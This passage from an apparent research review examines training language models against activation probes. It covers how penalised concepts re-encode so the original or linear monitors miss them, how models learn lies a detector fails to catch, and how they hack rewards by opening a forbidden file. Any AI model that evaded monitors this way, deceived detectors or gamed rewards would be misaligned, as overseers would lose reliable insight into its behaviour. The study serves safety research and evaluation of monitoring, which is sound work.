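A KL penalty seems to support the third premise, because it can tie a model to its starting point under either kind of training. The attached method in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* includes one, with the total loss

L = L_probe + β L_KL.

But the penalty is computed from output probabilities, while the probe loss is computed from activations. The activation that scores +3 has a probe loss of 1 + 3 = 4, and moving it by 4 against the readout's direction brings the loss to zero. If the next layer adds the same amount back, the model's outputs are unchanged and the KL divergence is zero, so raising β makes no difference. A real network may only be able to undo the shift approximately, but the KL divergence could still be small.

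The researchers also measure the KL penalty in that method on answers to a fixed pool of ordinary instructions, while the probe scores responses that the model has just written to the training prompts. This makes sense because a penalty on the harmful responses would work against the change in behavior they want. However, the penalty therefore doesn't directly limit how the scored activations move.

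A penalty on the movement of activations would be more relevant, but if it treated all directions equally, it would be very small for the reversal in the length-100 example. To protect the readout, it would have to penalize movement along w in particular, which the probe loss rewards.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* suggests that gradient descent generally takes the easiest route to doing well on the task. If the only route is to evade the probe, the probe has to be very robust. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, evasion only has to be harder than that. A KL penalty can therefore help in some cases by making evasion harder than the intended behavior, but it may just as easily make the intended behavior harder to learn, since changing behavior changes the outputs, while a feature can move without changing them.

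### Re-encoding a concept the task still needs

The best remaining argument for relying on the readout is that the model needs the concept. A chat model that refuses harmful requests has to recognise them, and its later layers already read harmfulness from a particular place in the activations. Removing or moving the concept should therefore make the model worse at its task.

Fel and colleagues tested this reasoning in a two-layer linear model. The model learns a task that depends on a concept, and the researchers then block the direction that carries the concept, so the output layer no longer receives anything along it. They treat this as the limiting case of a very strong penalty.

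Suppose a model has two independent inputs, c and u, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The concept is u, and c is everything else the task depends on. The correct answer is 2c + u. The encoder maps the inputs to the activation (c, u), and the output layer takes the dot product of this with the weights (2, 1), so the model is always right. If we block the second coordinate, the output layer receives (c, 0) and predicts 2c. The error δ (the prediction minus the correct answer) is then −u.

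If the loss is half the squared error, a gradient step of size η changes the vector along which the encoder writes u by

−η · E[δu] · Pw,

where E[δu] is the average of the error times the concept and Pw is the output layer's weight vector with the blocked part removed. Here E[δu] is −1 and Pw is (2, 0). With η = 0.1, the vector changes by (0.2, 0):

| | Encoder writes u along | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
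| Before the block | (0, 1) | 2c + u |
| Just after the block | (0, 1) | 2c |
| After one step | (0.2, 1) | 2c + 0.4u |
| After two steps | (0.32, 1) | 2.01c + 0.64u |
| End of training, with very small steps | (0.49, 1) | 2c + u |

The second entry of the vector, which holds the old encoding, stays at 1 throughout because no gradient passes through the blocked coordinate. A new encoding grows in the first coordinate, which the output layer already reads to get c, and by the end the model uses the concept as much as it did before. Under a penalty on the score, the old encoding would shrink instead, and the original readout would no longer detect the concept.

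The model's need for the concept preserves the information but not its direction. That need also causes the direction to change, because if the correct answer were 2c, the error after the block would be zero and no new encoding would grow. The later layers don't hold the concept in its old direction either, because the new encoding appears where they already read.

Re-encoding can be fast because the output weight of 2 is already in place and only the encoder has to change. In the earlier toy example, the new component grew slowly at first because both of its weights started near zero. Here, the regrowth starts at full speed on the first step.

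The result extends to networks with a residual stream, like those in language models. The gradient pushes every layer below the block to write the concept along the remaining directions. In one small such network, with 32-dimensional activations, a refitted linear readout fully recovered the concept within 100 steps after the block was applied, which is a failure at level 1 and a success at level 2.

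Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. If a model trains on mathematics written in pirate-speak, removing the "pirate" directions from the gradient doesn't stop it from learning to talk like a pirate, because it learns to represent the style another way. The essay gives no measurements for this. It also acknowledges that naively passing gradients through a probe makes the probe less effective. This admission is somewhat more credible because Goodfire develops methods for training on internal representations, and its researchers wrote both *Features as Rewards* and Fel and colleagues' paper.

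The length of training can change the outcome if other inputs partly predict the concept. Suppose c and u have a correlation of 0.9. The model can then quickly make up for the lost concept by relying more on c, and it returns to u only slowly. In a simplified version of the calculation, when the model has regained only 55% of its original reliance on u, it has already eliminated 96% of the extra loss that the block caused. With independent inputs, it would have to regain about 80% to eliminate as much. A short run can therefore make an intervention look more durable than it is.

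The block can also be refitted as the concept moves. Fel and colleagues tried this in a single run of the small residual network, recomputing the blocked direction at regular intervals. With 20 or more steps between refits, the concept kept returning in a form that a linear readout could detect. With 10 or fewer, a linear readout could recover at most 1.4% of the concept's variance, but a nonlinear one recovered 99%, and the model still used the concept. It had learned to store roughly the product of the concept and another input. This product is uncorrelated with the concept, so no linear readout can find it, but a later nonlinear layer can decode it.

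*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* treats this kind of outcome as a risk when developers refit probes during training, and as a smaller risk when the probes are frozen. The toy network shows that the outcome is possible in principle, but a network with seven inputs is a poor guide to how often it will occur. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, harmfulness stayed linearly readable in language models even though the probes were updated continuously.

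### Rewarding a wanted concept and penalising an unwanted one

*Features as Rewards* rewards something the developers want. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, the model can keep, retract or correct it, and another probe estimates the probability that a retraction or correction resolves the problem. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* instead penalises harmfulness or dishonesty.

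Penalising a dishonesty probe's score is mathematically the same as rewarding an honesty probe's score, because multiplying the first probe's weights and offset by −1 gives the second. In both cases, the gradient has a text term and a score term, and detaching removes the score term. A movement of 6 can change a score from −3 to +3 as easily as from +3 to −3.

Attached scores can also make two classes harder to separate, whether the loss penalizes or rewards the scores. Suppose a harmful response scores +3 and a harmless one −2. The loss max(0, 1 + z) pushes the harmful score down to −1 and doesn't change the harmless one, so the gap shrinks from 5 to 1. Now suppose the loss rewards the probability that a correction is good, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with the score s attached. If a good correction scores +4 and a bad one −1, the slope of this function is 0.018 at the good score and 0.197 at the bad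 one. The reward therefore pushes the bad score up 11 times as hard as the good one, which also shrinks the gap.

A penalty that damages its readout produces missed detections, while a reward that does so produces false approvals, which make the model look better than it is. A model can also avoid a penalty by saying nothing useful. Fel and colleagues point out that a silent model would score zero for harm, so they considered only versions that still answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. A model can't earn a reward with silence, but it can earn one with text that exaggerates whatever the probe responds to, so *Features as Rewards* multiplies the probe's score by ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.

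The re-encoding result depends less on whether the readout's score is added to or subtracted from the reward than on whether the rest of the objective conflicts with the score. Fel and colleagues trained a model on an arithmetic game in which a forbidden file contained the target number, and subtracted a readout's score for opening that file from the reward. Opening the file made the game easier, so the task favored what the readout penalised. But the target was also always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, so the model could earn the full reward without opening the file, and the objective didn't force a choice between the task and the readout.

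Harmfulness is a harder case because a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, and its activations during the answer may still carry information about the request. An attached penalty on the harmfulness score at every token of the answer could suppress that recognition along with the harmful text. If the model still needs the recognition, the toy model predicts that it will return along another direction. A reward for correcting false claims creates less of this conflict, since telling good corrections from bad ones helps a model earn the reward. If a readout survives use as a reward for corrections, that is therefore only weak evidence that a harmfulness readout would survive use as a penalty.

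## What happened when models were trained on their own readouts

A falling readout score alone doesn't show whether the training worked, so researchers also have to measure the behavior, the accuracy of the original readout and the accuracy of a refitted one. These can change independently. In several experiments, the behavior improved but the original readout was no longer accurate.

### Frozen and updated probes

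*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares probes that stay fixed during training with probes that change with the model. The researchers used two chat models that comply with most harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusal behavior. They fitted a linear probe at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. In each of up to 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the attached loss pushed the probe's score for every answer token towards −1 or lower.

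A frozen probe kept its initial weights throughout. A continuously updated probe trained for another 2,000 steps after every change to the model, using the same labelled answers but the current model's activations. In a third version, the researchers trained a new probe from scratch after each change.

An automated judge then rated the trained models' answers to 40 new harmful requests, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully useful for the harmful purpose). The researchers also refitted a linear probe on each trained model.

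| Probe during training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: refitted AUROC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Fitted from scratch each time | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With a frozen probe, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. With either kind of updated probe, harmfulness fell steeply, and the models retained at least 95% of their scores on general benchmarks. DPO on 750 pairs of answers reduced harmfulness to 0.15 in Mistral and 0.52 in Llama. An updated detector made of 16 probes on nonlinear features reduced it further, to 0.01 in Mistral and 0.05 in Llama.

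The refitted readout worked equally well whether training had failed or succeeded, so its AUROC indicates whether the concept is still in the activations but isn't evidence that the model behaves better. The figures are also slightly inflated because each is the best result from any layer, which makes this a level 4 test rather than a level 2 test. Choosing the best layer probably matters little here, since new probes worked at nearly every layer.

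A small example suggests why updating the probe makes such a difference. Suppose harmful answers score +3 and harmless ones −1, giving losses of 4 and 0. If training shifts all activations by 4 against the readout's direction, the scores become −1 and −5, and both losses are zero. A frozen probe then provides no further training signal. An updated probe raises its offset by 4, so harmful answers score +3 again and their loss returns to 4. Because a uniform shift no longer keeps the loss down, training has to make the activations of harmful answers more like those of harmless ones. Later layers produce the text from these activations, so the text tends to change too.

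The frozen-probe runs showed such a shift. The average scores of harmful and harmless answers both fell until the harmful average crossed the cutoff, but the two groups stayed separable. The updated probes turned by up to about 90° from their starting weights, the typical angle between two unrelated directions. The concept's direction may have turned less, since a probe's weights also depend on variation in the activations that is unrelated to the concept. When Fel and colleagues repeated this kind of training, the difference of means turned by up to 62° in Mistral and 58° in Llama.

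### Harmful requests answered as innocent ones

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers that models trained with updated probes gave to harmful requests. When a user asked the trained Llama model for a tutorial on making a bomb, its answer described a "bomb" in cooking as an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The answers varied in this way because the loss penalises activations that look harmful but doesn't specify what a good answer would be.

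In another of these recipes, a newly fitted probe rated the answer as harmless on average but still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The model apparently still associated the word with harm but no longer acted on that association. A developer would want this result, but it comes from only one recipe.

Further fine-tuning mostly undid the new behavior. Fine-tuning on 400 ordinary conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with the 16-probe detector from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct went only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suspect that further training easily overrides a small adapter, but they didn't test this.

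### Honesty

The same study trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes for dishonesty at 16 layers. The probes came from conversations in which the model had or hadn't followed an instruction to deceive. The study tested the model on MASK, which establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. The share of answers consistent with the model's beliefs rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several. The answers stayed coherent. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, one trained model answered that the dinosaur had existed.

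These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best of up to 30 checkpoints using the same 100 prompts they used to measure the gains. Still, this selection is unlikely to explain all of an increase of 0.16 to 0.28.

Refitted probes reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 on new examples of instructed deception, about the same as before training. On the MASK answers themselves, probes reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69–0.72 after. Training therefore improved a kind of honesty that the probes measured poorly. The MASK scores are more relevant to monitoring the model.

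### What an attached score does to the original readout

Fel and colleagues ran 1,000 held-out answers through each trained model and found that the original probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 training updates, whether the probe used in training was frozen or updated. This is more serious than a uniform shift in the probe's scores, which a new cutoff would repair. Updating the probe during training thus helps to change the behavior but does nothing to preserve the readout a developer had before training. A refitted linear probe still reached 0.84–0.86, so the failure was at level 1 only.

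Fel and colleagues compared this attached loss with their own method, which uses a detached score as a reward. Their readout is the difference of means between harmful and harmless answers. Each token's penalty is the discounted sum of the harm scores from that token onwards,

G = z₀ + γz₁ + γ²z₂ + …,

where z₀ is the token's own score and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and scores of 0, 2 and 4, the first token's penalty is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Training then makes tokens with high penalties less likely. One version computes the scores on the current model, and another on a frozen copy of the starting model, an arrangement that follows *Features as Rewards*. The results for Mistral were:

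| Training | Score | Harmfulness | New safe requests answered | Original readout, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| DPO | – | 0.25 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Updated probe as loss | Attached | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Difference of means as reward, current model | Detached | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Difference of means as reward, frozen copy | Detached | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |

In Llama, the original readout ended at 0.52 with the attached score and 0.85 with either detached one.

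The behavioral comparison favors the detached reward more than it should. Fel and colleagues tuned the strength, discount and number of samples per prompt for the detached reward, which is their own method, but tuned only the strength of the attached loss. Their method also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. Despite the 80% requirement for safe prompts, the frozen-copy model answered only 67% of the safe prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

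The result for the original readout is harder to explain away. Across all strengths tested, its AUROC ended between 0.52 and 0.74 with the attached loss and between 0.81 and 0.86 with the frozen-copy reward, so the ranges don't overlap.

The methods in the table differ in more than the gradient, since one uses a trained probe and the others use a difference of means. Two further experiments by Fel and colleagues help narrow down the cause. In the first, they used the same probe as a detached reward, and the original readout's AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86. In the second, they started from a loss computed on the frozen copy and added the attached loss of the initial probe. This addition alone lowered the original readout's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. Each run used a single seed, but both experiments indicate that the damage comes mainly from the score term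 of the gradient.

Training on a detached score disturbed the original readout about as little as DPO did, while training on an attached score disturbed it more. These results settle most of the dispute over the third premise, at least for these models.

### Longer training and other layers

The damage grew as training continued. After 400 updates with the attached loss, Mistral's original readout had an AUROC of 0.30, meaning it ranked a harmful answer below a harmless one 70% of the time. Refitted linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.83–0.87 across the layers.

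Reading from a different layer would not have avoided the problem. The loss acted at layer 19, but its gradient also passed through the layers below, and the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward.

A nonlinear readout improved on the refitted linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, and by about as much in a model trained without any penalty on harm. These results give little sign that the training made the encoding of harmfulness nonlinear, whereas frequent refitting did so in the small network used in the re-encoding experiments.

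### A large rotation with a working readout

As in ordinary post-training, how far a concept's direction turned poorly predicted whether its original readout still worked. Mistral's harmfulness direction turned by similar amounts under the two training methods, about 50° with the frozen-copy reward and 62° with the attached loss. But the original readout kept an AUROC of 0.84 with the frozen-copy reward and lost most of its accuracy with the attached loss.

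If the activations formed two round clusters, a rotation of 50° would have lowered an AUROC of 0.87 to about 0.77. Most of the rotation must therefore have been in directions that have little weight in the readout, as in the distilled models that Tsatsos tested.

### Reward hacking

Unlike the harmfulness experiments, the arithmetic game with the forbidden file gave the model another task to learn. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the game with GRPO for 150 updates, three times for each method.

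The researchers took the highest readout score from each attempt and compared it with the scores from 32 attempts at the same problem. An attempt whose score was one standard deviation above the group's average lost up to 0.4 points of reward. The penalty shrank when the rewards in a group were similar and vanished when they were equal.

Without the penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty along a random direction changed nothing. When the penalty used the readout's score, attached or detached, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end it solved 96–98% of the problems honestly. Dropping the attempts that opened the file before each update worked in only one run out of three.

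The behavior carried over to chess puzzles that the models had never trained on, which included a forbidden solution file. The starting model opened the file in 30% of puzzles, and the model trained without a penalty opened it in 99%. The models trained with a readout opened it in at most 0.4%.

All the penalised models behaved about equally well on the original game, but their readouts differed in accuracy. Fel and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on prohibited actions and the accuracy on permitted ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

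| Measurement | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original readout before training | 0.98 |
| Original readout, attached score | 0.57 |
| Original readout, other methods | 0.87–0.90 |
| Refitted readout, all methods | 0.97–0.98 |

Even the better of these outcomes would be a problem in practice, because a drop in balanced accuracy from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 means at least five times as many errors. Balanced accuracy depends on the cutoff, though, so some of the losses may come from shifted scores that a new cutoff would correct.

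The test used attempts written by the starting model. The trained models hardly ever opened the file, so they produced almost no prohibited actions to test on. A readout that detects the starting model's cheating might still miss the trained models' rare cheating, which could look different.

One of the detached versions computed the score on a separate, frozen Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It matched the others on the arithmetic game and did best at chess, solving 71% of puzzles honestly, compared with 48–60% for models scored on their own activations. If a separate model can supply the reward, the developer doesn't need the trained model's readout during training and can keep it for monitoring.

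### Sycophancy

In the sycophancy experiment, Fel and colleagues penalised the model for relying on a concept rather than for expressing it. They used DPO to train OLMo 3 7B to prefer a strong model's answers to a weak model's. Training on this data makes models more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objects, a form of sycophancy, although fewer than 1% of the examples look sycophantic. This is probably because the strong model is over ten times as sycophantic as the weak one, and DPO teaches the difference between them. Removing suspicious examples hardly reduced the sycophancy.

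The penalty was the square of the product of two factors. The first is how strongly the model's preference for an answer responds to movement along the sycophancy direction, and the second is how far the activation lies along that direction. If these are 0.5 and 4, the product is 2 and the penalty is 4. Halving either factor cuts the penalty to 1, so training can lower it by making the preference less sensitive to the direction or by shrinking the activation's component along it. The researchers recomputed the direction every ten steps.

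Sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept the gains in general ability. This also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues tracked the readouts in the smallest model, where the original readout's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. By the bell-curve formula, the separation between the two classes fell by 29%. A refitted linear probe separated the test replies perfectly at every step.

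The perfect score is less impressive because the replies came from ten templates, such as "I stand corrected" and "my answer does not change", so a refitted probe only had to detect those phrases. The measurements also come from a single run with the penalty, so they can't show how much of the original readout's decline DPO alone would have caused.

### Erased and nonlinear concepts in image classifiers

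In all three language-model settings, a refitted linear readout was enough. Fel and colleagues found worse failures in image classifiers, where they could control the data completely. They trained DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the 2,066 training images, every landbird appeared over land and every waterbird over water, so the model could predict the labels from the background alone. After ordinary training, it classified only 51.6% of images correctly for the hardest combination of bird and background. Penalizing reliance on the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%.

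The effect on the background concept depended on the penalty. When the penalty covered only how strongly the output responded to the background direction, the original readout's AUROC stayed near 1. When the last layer was penalised on the product of that response and the activation's position along the direction, as in the sycophancy experiment, the AUROC fell towards 0.5, and so did that of a refitted nonlinear readout. Activations for images with land and water backgrounds had ended up in the same place, which suggests that the model had stopped encoding the background at that layer. Updating the readout there can't help in such a case. Blocking the gradient through the activation's position prevented the erasure.

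The switch to erasure was abrupt, and it came sooner with a stronger penalty. The sycophancy experiment may have stayed below the threshold for this switch. Nobody has yet shown where that threshold is in a language model.

The nonlinear case came from a different intervention, in which Fel and colleagues transformed the activations at layer 9 so that images with land and water backgrounds had the same average activation. The original readout dropped to an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear one reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear readout stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear readouts worked again. A developer who checked only linear probes at layer 9 would have concluded that the model no longer represented the background, even though the information was still fully available to later layers.

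### When the text changes to suit the detector

Detaching the score, or computing it on a frozen copy, protects the readout, but training can still exploit it by changing the text. In the long runs of Fel and colleagues, the frozen-copy reward kept the original readout at 0.85 in Mistral after 400 updates and at 0.86 in Llama after 1,000, and measured harmfulness was still 0.01. But the answers to harmful requests had turned into long moralising passages or strings of refusal phrases that ran to the length limit, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests. The readout and harm scores did not reflect this loss of usefulness. Long training with the attached loss ruined both the text and the readout.

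Some studies have also found models learning to satisfy a detector without changing the underlying behavior. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured how often this happens. They built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and used 5% of them to fit a lie detector to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Simulated raters then labelled the rest with the detector's help. The raters gave an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%.

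Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels, using either GRPO with a reward model or DPO. In training, the detector only supplied the labels, and it always used the original model's activations. The experiment therefore has no score term. It shows what happens when only the text can change, but it can't show whether a readout survives in the trained model.

With GRPO, the result depended on how many lies the detector caught:

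- When it caught 95%, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers.
- When it caught 57%, the trained model lied in 93% of them.

The models' behavior changed at a detection rate of around 70–75%. Below that, they lied more than 85% of the time. Lying earned more than telling the truth only because the models had learned to produce lies that the detector missed more often than those in the dataset. If their lies had been as easy to catch as the dataset's, a model would have earned 2 · 0.43 − 1 · 0.57 = 0.29 points per lie at the 57% detection rate, much less than the single point for the truth.

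DPO doesn't sample answers from the model during training, so the model can't learn by trial and error which answers succeed. Lying rates after DPO were below 25% at realistic detection rates, for example 15% when the detector caught 82% of lies.

A strong KL penalty also helped. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of GRPO's answers were undetected lies under a weak penalty, but raising the penalty brought the lying rate down towards zero. This worked because a KL penalty limits changes to the text, which was the only thing that could change here, and because the reference model was fairly honest to begin with.

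The rest of the training objective probably explains why these results differ from those of the harmfulness experiments, where detached rewards changed the behavior very effectively. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth, so training rewarded the model for lies that went undetected, whereas nothing in the harmfulness training rewarded a harmful answer. Most commercial post-training probably falls somewhere between the two, because people sometimes prefer a flattering or confident falsehood.

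### Small models and short runs

All these language models are small by current standards. The readout measurements come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend across models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but larger models might need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their mostly favorable results would hold for models as large as the leading ones.

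The harmfulness, honesty and lie-detector experiments also trained low-rank adapters rather than all the weights, which may limit how much training can change the way a model represents a concept. Many of the results come from one run each. The reward-hacking comparison used three runs, making it the best replicated of the language-model results on readouts, and it found a large difference between attached and detached scores.

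Nearly all the experiments penalised something unwanted. They give little direct evidence about rewarding a wanted concept.

The most worrying limit is the length of training, because the experiments show damage growing as training continues. Most runs lasted 30 to 150 updates, while developers of reasoning models have trained for thousands. With the attached loss, Mistral's original readout was damaged after 50 updates and reversed after 400. With the frozen-copy reward, the readout held up over the same period, but the answers got worse.
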